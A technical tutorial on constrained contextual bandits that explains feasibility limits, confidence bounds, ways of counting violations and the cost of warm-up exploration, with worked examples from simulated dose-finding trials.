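# Keeping a contextual bandit within a safety limit while it explores

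## Contextual bandits with a limit on cost

In a contextual bandit problem, a program makes the same kind of decision many times. It sees some information about each case before it decides, and afterwards learns only how its own choice turned out. A news site has this problem when it chooses an article for each visitor. If a visitor ignores an article on football, the site never finds out whether they would have clicked on one about pensions. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, tested an algorithm for this problem on a log of over 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. The algorithm earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard method that treated all visitors alike.

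Some bad choices do harm or lose money, rather than just wasting a click as a badly chosen article does, and there is often a limit on how much harm or loss is acceptable. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of a company that sends notifications through its app. Notifications raise engagement but also drive some users to opt out. The company wants to maximize engagement while keeping opt-outs, the cost in this example, below a threshold. It knows neither effect in advance, so it may have to send notifications and accept the resulting opt-outs to learn how many they cause.

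### One round of the problem

For example, Lee, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Constrained Learning for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, simulated a drug trial with three subgroups of patients and six doses. In each round, a patient arrives, and the learner sees the patient's subgroup (the context) and picks a dose (the action). It then observes whether the drug worked (the reward) and whether the patient had a toxic reaction (the cost), each recorded as 1 or 0. It does not observe what the other five doses would have done to the same patient.

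One patient's outcome is mostly chance. What matters is the mean cost c(x,a) of action a in context x, here the probability that the dose causes a toxic reaction in that subgroup. The limit τ is 0.35. These are some of the true values in the simulation, which the learner does not know:

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Dose 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, subgroup 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
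| Toxicity, subgroup 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Efficacy, subgroup 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

An action is *feasible* in a context if its mean cost there is at most τ. Dose 5 is feasible for subgroup 1 but not for subgroup 2, so the list of permitted doses must depend on the subgroup. A *violation* is a round in which the learner chooses an infeasible action (some authors define it instead by the cost that actually occurs, or by the average cost over the run). The *excess* Γ of an infeasible action is its mean cost minus τ, which is 0.10 for dose 5 in subgroup 2 and 0.25 for dose 6.

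A *safe action* is one that the learner knows from the start to be feasible in every context. For a company, it might be the policy already in use. In a trial, it might be a placebo, which *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) suggests adding so that at least one option always meets the limit. Doses 1 to 4 are feasible for all three subgroups, but none of them is a safe action because nobody knows this at the start. The *slack* is the limit minus the safe action's cost, τ − c₀. A placebo with no toxic effects has a slack of 0.35, and an established treatment that harms a quarter of patients has a slack of 0.10. Pacchiano and colleagues use "safety gap" to mean the slack, while Chen and colleagues use it to mean the excess.

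*Regret* measures how much reward the learner gives up compared with always choosing the best feasible action. For subgroup 2 that action is dose 4, which works half the time. Dose 3 works 30% of the time, so each patient who gets it adds 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 to the regret. Dose 5 works 60% of the time and adds −0.10, so a learner can lower its regret by breaking the limit. Regret therefore means little without a count of violations. Chen and colleagues address this by counting, in each round, either the lost reward or the excess over the limit, whichever is larger, so dose 5 adds 0.10.

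### Confidence bounds for a single action

Suppose n patients in one subgroup have received the same dose, and a fraction ĉ of them had toxic reactions. How far can the true mean c lie from ĉ? Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that needs no knowledge of the distribution, only that the costs are independent and lie between 0 and 1. The probability that c exceeds ĉ by w or more is at most exp(−2nw²). Setting this equal to a failure probability δ and solving for w gives the half-width

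w = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The same reasoning works in the other direction, so ĉ + w is an upper confidence bound on the mean cost and ĉ − w is a lower one. Each is wrong with probability at most δ. At δ = 0.01, the half-width w is 0.48 after 10 tries, 0.15 after 100 and 0.05 after 1,000. The mean cost is therefore still almost entirely uncertain after ten patients, and halving the width always takes four times the data.

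That calculation covers one bound, checked once. A learner checks bounds on every action after every round, and a single wrong one may be enough to cause a violation. The usual remedy is a union bound, which uses the fact that the chance of at least one bound failing is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The simulated trial treats up to 400 patients and has 18 combinations of subgroup and dose, so the learner could consult at most 18 × 400 lower bounds and as many upper ones, or 14,400 bounds. Giving each a failure probability of δ/14,400 keeps the chance of any failure to at most δ. After 100 tries, this less than doubles the half-width, from 0.15 to 0.27, because the half-width depends on δ only through a logarithm.

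*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) derives an interval that holds for every number of tries at once, so the learner doesn't have to fix the length of the run in advance. Rescaled to costs between 0 and 1, the formula gives 0.23 for the same 18 combinations after 100 tries.

### Ruled out, cleared or undecided

Comparing an action's bounds with the limit puts it in one of three states. The data have *ruled out* the action if its lower bound is above τ, and have *cleared* it if its upper bound is at most τ. Otherwise the action is *undecided*. Here are four doses in subgroup 2 after some invented results, with the limit at 0.35 and the simple half-widths for δ = 0.01:

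| Dose | Patients | Toxic reactions | Bounds on mean cost | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 0.48 | undecided |
| 3 | 100 | 15 | 0 to 0.30 | cleared |
| 5 | 100 | 45 | 0.30 to 0.60 | undecided |
| 6 | 100 | 60 | 0.45 to 0.75 | ruled out |

Doses 1 and 5 are undecided for different reasons. Dose 5 is over the limit, but by too little for 100 patients to show it. Dose 1 is almost harmless, but ten patients without a reaction are too few to prove it. Hoeffding's bound is loose when reactions are rare. The type of bound that Chen and colleagues use, which suits yes-or-no outcomes, would lower the upper limit for dose 1 to 0.37 at the same δ, which is still too high. With the whole-run half-width of 0.27 instead of 0.15, all four doses would be undecided even after 310 patients from one subgroup.

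Much of the disagreement between methods is about how to treat undecided actions. Chen and colleagues permit every action that the data have not ruled out, which here includes dose 5. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, permit only cleared actions, which excludes dose 1. They also point out that this restriction leaves the learner very few actions to choose from in the early rounds, when nearly all are still undecided.

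If results for one action carry no information about the others, the stricter rule prevents the learner from ever trying an action it doesn't already know is safe. Pacchiano and colleagues observe that the learner cannot estimate an action's cost without trying it, and trying it may break the rule. Repeating the safe action teaches the learner nothing about dose 4. To clear an untried action, the learner needs some assumption that connects the actions.

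### Sharing data between actions with a linear model

The most common such assumption is linearity. Each pairing of a context with an action has a feature vector x, a list of d numbers that might include the dose, the patient's kidney function and the product of the two. The mean cost is ⟨x, μ*⟩, a weighted sum of the features with weights μ* that are unknown but the same for all actions. Each trial of one action therefore provides information about the weights, and so about the costs of other actions.

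To estimate the weights from n past trials with features x₁, …, xₙ and observed costs C₁, …, Cₙ, the learner uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ > 0 on large weights:

V = λI + Σ xₛxₛᵀ,  μ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ Cₛxₛ.

The matrix V is the learner's record of where it has been. Each trial adds to V in the direction of its own feature vector, so V is large in directions the learner has tried often and no larger than λ in directions it has never tried. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds and for all actions at once, the mean cost lies in the interval

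⟨x, μ̂⟩ ± β‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the V⁻¹ norm √(xᵀV⁻¹x) and

β = R√( d ln((1 + nL²/λ)/δ) ) + √λ·S.

Here R measures the noise (R = ½ is enough for costs between 0 and 1), L is the maximum length of a feature vector, and S is a known upper bound on the length of μ*. The last term, √λ·S, accounts for the bias from the penalty.

In a small example with two drugs, the features are the amount of each, so a full dose of drug A is (1, 0) and a full dose of drug B is (0, 1). A hundred patients have had a full dose of A and three have had a full dose of B. With λ = L = S = 1 and δ = 0.01, V has 101 and 4 on its diagonal and β is 3.15. The half-width for a full dose of A is 3.15/√101 = 0.31. For B it is 3.15/√4 = 1.58, which is wider than the whole range of possible costs. Nobody has received half a dose of A, but its half-width is only 0.16 because its feature vector points in the same direction as those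 of the hundred full doses. The half-width for half a dose of each drug is 0.80, nearly all of it due to B.

The width for an action therefore depends on how much past data lies along its direction. The number of times the learner has tried that exact action matters only through this data. If no past data lies along that direction, only the penalty λ limits the width, and ridge regression estimates the action's cost as exactly zero. The width is then the only sign that the estimate is unreliable, so a learner that used the estimate alone would treat the least familiar drug as the most harmless one.

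Li and colleagues had used an interval of the same form, interpreting √(xᵀV⁻¹x) as the standard deviation of the prediction and replacing β with a constant that equals 2.63 at δ = 0.01. Their derivation assumes that past results are independent, which is false when the learner chooses actions based on earlier results, as any bandit algorithm does. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues name the paper among several that made this mistake. Their own β is valid however the actions are chosen. The difference matters more for costs than for clicks, because if the intervals fail with probability greater than δ, the learner may allow actions that are over the limit.

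### Why optimism about reward leads to risky actions

Bandit algorithms first used confidence bounds to find high rewards, without a limit on cost. The standard rule, upper-confidence-bound learning (UCB), computes a confidence interval for each action's mean reward and chooses the action with the highest upper end. This principle is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The upper end can be high because the estimated reward is high or because the interval is wide. If the chosen action gives a poor reward, the new result narrows the interval and lowers its upper end, so the learner moves on to another action. This is a very efficient way to explore when the worst possible outcome is a poor reward.

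The same rule becomes dangerous when actions also have costs. Each trial returns both a reward and a cost for the chosen action, so the two estimates rest on the same trials. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026), which presents an algorithm for choosing doses for individual patients, uses a single matrix for both. An action with a wide reward interval therefore has a wide cost interval too, and UCB's bonus for uncertainty about reward also favors actions whose cost is uncertain. In the example of the two drugs, suppose the estimated efficacy is 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B. With the same β for rewards, UCB scores A at 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91 and B at 0.30 + 1.58 = 1.88. It therefore gives the next patient drug B, even though there is almost no data on B's toxicity.

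In a simulated trial by Lee and colleagues, UCB run on efficacy alone averaged 0.32 toxic reactions per patient, against 0.19 for their own method, which estimates toxicity and is designed to keep it within the limit of 0.35. Although UCB's average was also below the limit, at least three patients in ten must have received an infeasible dose, because no feasible dose in the simulation has a toxicity above 0.20 and no infeasible dose exceeds 0.60. UCB's optimism is probably not the only cause. The stronger doses in this trial are also more effective, so a learner that ignored toxicity would have tended to choose them even with perfect knowledge of efficacy. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

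The learner needs a cost estimate that can rule out an action even when its estimated reward is high. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a dosing algorithm with separate models for efficacy and safety. In the paper's tests, the algorithm balanced efficacy and safety better than contextual bandits based only on efficacy.

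## Deciding what counts as a violation

A learner can keep one kind of limit and break another in most rounds, so the choice of limit has to come before the choice of method. If the average toxicity of the doses given to subgroup 2 of the simulated trial must not exceed 0.35, the most effective plan is to give dose 5 to 60% of the patients and dose 4 to the rest. The average toxicity is then 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.35, and the treatment works for 56% of patients, compared with 50% on dose 4 alone. But dose 5 is infeasible for this subgroup because its toxicity is 0.45, so the same plan breaks the limit for 60% of patients if the limit applies to each patient separately.

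Five kinds of limit are common:

| Limit on | Condition |
|---|---|
| Mean cost of each chosen action | c(xₜ, aₜ) ≤ τ in every round t |
| Realized cost of each round | P(Cₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − q in every round t |
| Average cost of the randomized policy | Σₐ πₜ(a) c(xₜ, a) ≤ τ in every round t |
| Total over the run | C₁ + … + C_T ≤ τT |
| Running comparison with a baseline | r(x₁, a₁) + … + r(xₜ, aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) [r(x₁, b₁) + … + r(xₜ, bₜ)] after every round t |

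Here Cₜ is the cost that actually occurs in round t, πₜ(a) is the probability that the learner picks action a, and T is the number of rounds. In the last row, r is the mean reward and bₜ is the action the baseline policy would have chosen. The user sets the tolerances q and α.

### Limits that apply in every round

The definition of a feasible action uses the limit on mean cost, which applies to the risk the learner takes, whatever happens afterwards. One patient in five on dose 4 has a toxic reaction, but these reactions are not violations. Since the learner doesn't know the mean costs, Pacchiano and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the condition holds in every round.

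Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the realized cost instead, because stronger actions often have more variable results as well as higher average costs. In their model, a dose of strength g, between 0 and 1, produces the cost C = g(m + ξ), where m is the patient's mean cost at full strength and ξ is noise. The dose therefore multiplies the noise along with the mean. They show that the limit holds with probability at least 1 − q whenever

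g (m + κ√(2 ln(1/q))) ≤ τ,

where κ is a known bound on the spread of the noise. Suppose that m = 0.5, κ = 0.2 and τ = 0.35. A limit on the mean permits a strength of 0.70, but at that strength symmetric noise puts half of such patients over 0.35. With q = 0.05, the condition on realized cost permits only 0.35, or half the dose. Part of this caution comes from not knowing the shape of the noise. If the learner knew it to be normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, a strength of 0.42 would be low enough.

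The tolerance q applies to each round separately, so a trial of 400 patients at q = 0.05 could still have 20 overruns on average. Some applications need a limit on the chance of even one overrun. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, including one of this type, which caps the probability that an agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode. By the union bound, setting q = 0.05/400 keeps the chance of any overrun in the trial at or below 5%. If all the patients were like the one above, the permitted strength would then fall to 0.26.

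When costs are either 0 or 1, a limit on the realized cost is equivalent to a limit on the mean cost. The cost is below 0.35 only if no toxic reaction occurs, so the condition requires the mean to be at most q. At q = 0.05, only doses 1 and 2 would meet it in subgroup 2.

A limit on the randomized policy applies before the learner randomly draws a dose. If the learner picks dose 5 with probability 0.6 each time, the plan that opened this section meets this limit for every patient, but each patient still receives one dose and bears its full risk. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, also study a version of the limit that averages over contexts. Suppose that subgroups 1 and 2 are equally large and everyone receives dose 5. The average toxicity is (0.20 + 0.45)/2 = 0.325, which is below the limit, even though dose 5 is infeasible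 for every patient in subgroup 2.

*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) justifies limiting each instance with a similar example from video uploads. A policy could meet a limit on overall reliability while making high-quality uploads less reliable and leaving the reliability of low-quality uploads unchanged. Applying the limit in every context prevents this, but Pandit and colleagues then need a policy that meets the limit with room to spare in every context, rather than only on average. In return, the stricter version works for any sequence of contexts, while the averaged version assumes that contexts arrive at random from a fixed distribution that the learner knows.

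### Limits on a running total

In *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013), each action uses up part of a fixed stock, such as goods for sale or money for purchases, and the run ends when total consumption exceeds that stock. This limit doesn't restrict any single round, so the learner may use up most of the stock early. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tightens the limit by requiring the expected total to be within it after every round. The learner may then consume less early and more later, but it may not exceed the limit early and make up for it later.

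It also matters whether the limit applies to the expected total or to the actual total in each run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example where an agent can either repeat a step that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or stop. If the damage must never exceed 5 units, the best policy takes the step five times and stops. If only the *expected* damage must not exceed 5, the paper's optimal policy takes the step with probability 5/6 each time and otherwise stops. Both policies bring an average reward of 5, but the second causes at least 10 units of damage in about one run in six.

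The comparison with a baseline uses reward instead of cost. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that wants to test new content on its web page but cannot let its revenue fall more than 10% below the usual level at any time (α = 0.1). If the usual page earns 0.50 per visitor, the company must average at least 0.45, so each visitor to that page adds 0.05 to a reserve that can cover shortfalls on other pages. After nine such visitors, the reserve is 0.45, exactly enough to show the tenth visitor a page that may earn nothing. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the comparison to problems in which the baseline's choice depends on the context.

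Two variants of this limit are stricter in practice. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the comparison to each round separately, so the company could never show a page that earns less than 0.45 on average, however much it had saved. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) keeps the running total but counts the rewards that actually occur. Under that rule, a company that starts with a new page breaks the limit if the first visitor doesn't click, even if the new page is better.

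### A problem with two actions

Chen and colleagues use a very small problem to show how far these limits differ. Action 1 has a mean reward of 1/2 and a mean cost of 0. Action 2 has a mean reward of 1 and a mean cost of 1, the worst possible. If the learner uses action 2 in a fraction p of rounds, then

average reward = (1 − p)/2 + p = (1 + p)/2, and average cost = p.

Reward rises with p, so the best plan under an average limit raises p until the cost reaches τ.

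With τ = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, a limit on the total permits 100 uses of action 2, the dangerous action. The best plan earns 550, compared with 500 for action 1 alone. Chen and colleagues describe a plan that uses action 2 for the first 100 rounds and then switches, so all the harm falls on those cases. A limit on the policy average leads to the same number of dangerous rounds but spreads them out, because the best policy picks action 2 with probability 0.1 in every round.

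A limit on the mean cost of each action forbids action 2, and so does a limit on realized cost, because action 2 always has a cost of 1. The best plan under either limit is to take action 1 in every round. A limit that uses action 1 as a baseline for reward permits action 2 in all 1,000 rounds, because action 2 earns more and the comparison doesn't include cost. A baseline limit protects people from harm only if the reward already includes that harm.

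Better learning does not reduce the number of dangerous rounds under the average limits. Even a learner that knew all four means would use action 2 in a tenth of the rounds, and a learner that used it much less would have high regret against that plan. Each use of action 2 adds the excess of 0.9 to Chen and colleagues' measure of regret, so a learner that does well on this measure uses the action in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

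### Three ways to add up violations

Papers also differ in how they total the violations in a run. For a limit on the mean cost of each action, the three usual measures are

- the number of violations, N: how many rounds have c(xₜ, aₜ) > τ;
- the summed excess, S = Σ max(0, c(xₜ, aₜ) − τ);
- the net excess, A = Σ (c(xₜ, aₜ) − τ).

Here is an invented sequence of ten patients from subgroup 2, with the limit at 0.35:

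| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Mean cost | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Cost minus limit | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.25 | −0.34 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Running sum | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.19 |

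Six patients received an infeasible dose, so N = 6. Their excesses add up to S = 5 × 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is the expected number of toxic reactions among these six beyond what the limit allows. The other four patients' risks were below the limit by 0.94 in total, so A = 0.75 − 0.94 = −0.19, and the run stayed within the limit by the net measure.

N can also change a lot while S changes little or not at all. Three patients on dose 6 would produce the same S as the six in the table. A hundred patients whose doses were 0.001 over the limit would add 100 to N but only 0.1 to S.

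*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls the offsetting in the net excess A "error cancellations". This offsetting can go on forever. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, the cost alternates between ε above and ε below the limit. A never exceeds ε, yet half the rounds are over the limit and the summed excess S grows to εT/2. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that this pattern can occur even when A is zero, whereas if S grows more slowly than the number of rounds, violations are small in most rounds. A guarantee that S grows this slowly is also harder to prove.

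Pandit and colleagues also found this difference in simulations of choosing controllers for a drone and a building. The summed excess was 6 to 9 times as large under two methods that adjust to the net excess as under their own method, which does not carry slack forward from earlier rounds.

The same word can therefore describe quite different results. Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm has zero violation after a fixed number of rounds, where the violation at a given point is the amount by which the expected running total exceeds the limit. In the table, the running sum is positive after seven of the ten patients but negative after patients 5, 7 and 10, so by a measure of this kind the violation is zero at those three points. Their result means that later caution has made up for the early excess, though some later actions may still be infeasible.

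Costs above and below the limit can also cancel within a round. Pandit and colleagues set negative excesses to zero, but they compute each excess from the policy's average cost. In the two-action problem, a policy that picks action 2 with probability 0.1 therefore has a summed excess of zero. If the excess is instead computed from the actions the learner takes, the sum over 1,000 rounds is about 90, because the learner takes action 2 about 100 times and exceeds the limit by 0.9 each time. To compare two results, a reader needs to know both the measure and whether it applies to policies or to actions.

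### Which limit suits which use

An average limit is reasonable when caution in one round can make up for excess in another, as is usually true of money. Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget* says that most Google Ads campaigns can spend up to twice their average daily budget in a single day, but no more than 30.4 times that budget in a month. An advertiser with an average daily budget of $100 could therefore spend $200 on each of 15 days if spending over the rest of the month totaled no more than $40. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* explains that traffic varies and a fixed daily cap would waste the busiest days. The net excess is the right measure here because the advertiser pays the total and benefits from the flexibility.

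A company that needs a steady income has more reason to choose the running comparison with a baseline, since a good final total doesn't help if it runs out of cash halfway. Wu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, checking revenue only at the end does not allow faster learning. Their lower bound on regret holds even with only that final check, and their algorithm nearly matches it while meeting the limit throughout.

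App notifications are a less clear case. Pacchiano and colleagues use them to illustrate a limit on each action, but a limit on the policy average is enough if the company mainly cares about how many users it loses overall. That limit should still hold in every context if the company doesn't want to drive away one group of users while keeping the rest.

For patients, the case against averaging is strong. Chen and colleagues argue that alternating between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses does no good, because safety has to hold for each individual. This favors a limit on each action in each context, with N and S as the measures, and also a limit on realized cost if strong doses have unpredictable effects.

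Pacchiano and colleagues argue the opposite. Strict limits often make strategies too conservative, and if trying one action gives no information about the others, the learner can never move beyond the one known to be safe. Limiting the average instead lets it explore. For example, a trial with a harmless placebo could give an untested drug to 35% of patients from the first round, because even if the drug were toxic to all of them, the average toxicity would be only 0.35. This is a good argument for accepting some risk in order to learn, but a weak one for measuring that risk by the average, because the trial could continue to harm 35% of its patients after the results showed that the drug was toxic.

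Chen and colleagues avoid both extremes by accepting small violations for a few patients to find a good dose, while counting each violation and aiming to make them rare as the trial goes on. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) call this requirement soft enforcement in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*. It allows S to grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Hard enforcement requires S to stay at zero throughout the run with high probability, which is possible only if the learner knows a safe action at the start.

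## Counting the violations a warm-up causes

Many bandit algorithms begin with a *warm-up*, a block of rounds in which the learner tries the actions on a fixed schedule or at random. This is a form of *forced exploration*, meaning that earlier results do not affect what the learner tries next. If some actions are infeasible, the learner therefore keeps breaking the limit until the warm-up ends. The expected number of violations is easy to calculate before the run starts, given a guess at how often each action is infeasible.

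### Why algorithms force early exploration

An algorithm that treats each action separately has to try every action at least once, because an untried action has no estimate and its Hoeffding half-width is undefined. Chen and colleagues do this in the first K rounds, where K is the number of actions, and then rely on confidence bounds. Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, use the same warm-up in an algorithm that predicts rewards with neural networks. Their version for linear models skips it, which is possible because the penalty λ gives even an untried action an interval of finite width.

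One try is very little data, and a learner that follows its own estimates may never collect more. *POLAR* (Li and Li, 2026) studies a server that stores many small add-ons for a language model and picks one for each request. Only a few add-ons fit in fast memory, and the rest take longer to load. An add-on that looks poor or slow gets few requests, so its estimate stays unreliable and the server can't tell whether it belongs in fast memory. One of the paper's algorithms therefore begins each epoch with a block of forced rounds, in which every add-on takes several turns whatever its estimate. With 15 add-ons, ten request features, δ = 0.05 and the algorithm's free constant set to 1, there are 1,500 forced rounds before the first ordinary one. The ordinary part doubles in length each epoch, but the forced rounds outnumber the ordinary ones in each of the first twelve epochs.

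Bad actions can also be worth trying because they are informative. In the experiments of *Learning What to Recommend* (2026), trying some low-reward actions made it much easier to identify the best action, but algorithms designed for low regret avoided them. Harmful actions could be informative too. For example, a dose that is too strong for routine use might reveal the most about how toxicity rises with dose.

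Nonlinear models add another reason. In a logistic model, the probability of a toxic reaction is μ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights. This keeps the probability between 0 and 1, but the curve is nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.0099 at a probability of 0.01. Where reactions are very rare, even a large change in the weights barely changes the outcomes, so each patient's outcome provides little information about the weights.

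The usual measure of this problem is κ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope possible within the known range of z. If that range is −5 to 5, κ is 150. If it is −7 to 7, κ is about 1,100.

*Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2022) explains how a warm-up helps. The width of a confidence interval depends on the slope at the true weights, which the learner doesn't know. It can use the slope at its estimate instead, but only if the two slopes are similar. They differ by a factor of at most e^D, where D is the most that two plausible sets of weights can disagree about z for any action. The warm-up reduces D to 1, so the slopes agree to within a factor of 2.7. This takes data in every direction, because D covers all actions. In each round of the warm-up, the learner tries the action it is least certain about, regardless of its reward.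 Each try counts as only 1/κ of a full observation, to allow for the flattest part of the curve, so the length of the warm-up is proportional to κ.

*Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited* (2026) keeps a warm-up for a similar purpose. The warm-up ends when the squared norm ‖x‖² = xᵀV⁻¹x is at most 1/(κL) for every action, where L is an upper bound on the slope. An action needs about κL tries to meet this condition if its feature vector has length 1 and it shares no features with the other actions.

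### How long warm-ups last

Faury and colleagues estimate that, for typical values of κ, the learner chooses at random for the first few thousand rounds. Some other methods have warm-ups proportional to κ², which is 22,500 for κ = 150. In Faury and colleagues' experiments, where they consider κ comparable to real applications, the prescribed warm-up would have lasted longer than the entire run.

Sun and colleagues prove a regret bound for a wider family of models that includes the logistic one. Their proof uses a warm-up of order d⁴(ln T)³ rounds, where d is the number of features. An earlier analysis needed d⁹. Even the shorter warm-up is far too long to be practical, since d⁴(ln T)³ is about 125 million with the 20 features and 10,000 rounds of their experiments. They used 500 rounds instead, and their algorithm performed competitively. Their proof covers that warm-up only if the constant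 hidden in the order is smaller than 1 in 250,000.

The length of other warm-ups depends mainly on how long the run is. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) analyzes a two-action problem in which the learner picks each action with probability ½ for the first 2⌈√T⌉ of T rounds. That is 200 rounds in a run of 10,000 and 2,000 in a run of a million, so the warm-up gets longer but takes up a smaller share of the run.

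Faury and colleagues see a further difficulty when the available actions change with the context. Even if a schedule sets which actions the learner tries, the learner can't control which contexts arrive, so proofs for such warm-ups need strong assumptions about how contexts arise.

A check in each round can replace the warm-up. The learner starts with the full range of plausible weights and, from the first round, chooses actions by their optimistic rewards. Before it sees the outcome, it computes what its next estimate would be after a success and after a failure. It then compares the slope at each of these estimates with the slope at a reference estimate, which does not depend on the outcome. If the reference slope is at most twice each of the other two, the learner uses the result to update its main estimate. Otherwise it uses the result only to narrow the range of plausible weights, which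 makes later checks more likely to succeed. The number of failed checks is at most of order κ. In the published experiments no check failed, so the learner ran without forced exploration. The regret bound has the same order as with a warm-up and holds for any sequence of contexts.

Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, remove the warm-up through the proof alone. Their algorithm is optimistic from the first round, and in their analysis κ affects only a part of the regret bound that grows logarithmically with the length of the run. That part is still exponential in the largest possible size of the weights. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) also presents a method without a warm-up, but suggests adding one to improve the bound's dependence on the size of the weights.

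So a published algorithm may have a long warm-up because the proof needs it, not because the learner would fail without it. That is a good reason to question the warm-up's length before using the algorithm on patients or customers. But dropping the warm-up removes only the scheduled exploration. All these algorithms ignore cost, so an optimistic learner can still choose an infeasible action in any round.

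### The expected number of violations

Suppose the warm-up tries action a a total of nₐ times, and let pₐ be the share of contexts in which a is infeasible. If the schedule takes no account of the context, each try of a is a violation with probability pₐ. Expectations add up even when the rounds are not independent, so the expected number of violations is

E[N] = Σₐ nₐ pₐ.

Here is an invented warm-up with five actions and 1,000 rounds:

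| Action | Tries | Share of contexts where infeasible | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.30 | 60 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 190 |

Nearly one round in five breaks the limit, and action 4 causes more than half of the violations. If the contexts are independent, the variance of the number of violations is Σ nₐ pₐ(1 − pₐ) = 119.5, so the standard deviation is 11. About 95% of such warm-ups would therefore have between 169 and 211 violations. A warm-up of 3,000 rounds with the same mix of actions would have about 570 violations, and Faury and colleagues consider lengths in that range typical.

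The same sum works for the simulated drug trial. Suppose the patients are split equally between subgroups 1 and 2, and each of the six doses goes to 20 patients chosen at random. Dose 5 is infeasible for half of the patients and dose 6 for all of them, so the expected number of violations is 10 + 20 = 30 among 120 patients.

Replacing pₐ with a's average excess over the limit, counted as zero in contexts where a is feasible, gives the expected summed excess S instead of the expected count. For the same 120 patients, dose 5 exceeds the limit by 0.10 in one subgroup and by 0 in the other, an average of 0.05. Dose 6 exceeds it by 0.10 in subgroup 1 and 0.25 in subgroup 2, an average of 0.175. The expected summed excess is 20 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.175 = 4.5 toxic reactions beyond what the limit allows.

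The formula assumes that the choice of action is unrelated to the context. If doctors tended to give action 4 to frail patients, pₐ would have to be the share among those patients, which could be much higher than 0.50. The formula also uses shares that are unknown before the run, so a cautious planner can set pₐ = 1 for every action that is not known to be safe. In the example with five actions, if only action 1 is known to be safe, this raises the figure from 190 to 800. The planner can reduce either figure by giving fewer tries to the actions that seem most dangerous, but this widens the intervals for those actions.

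### Five doses of an arthritis drug

How long must a warm-up be if its purpose is to find out which actions are infeasible? Chen and colleagues run simulations based on a randomized phase 2 trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, with infections as the cost. They set the limit at 0.21:

| Dose | 0 mg | 25 mg | 75 mg | 150 mg | 300 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection rate | 0.160 | 0.259 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.293 |
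| Rate minus limit | −0.050 | +0.049 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.083 |

The second and fifth doses are infeasible. This problem has no contexts, so the share pₐ is 1 for these two doses and 0 for the other three. The 300 mg dose is also the most effective.

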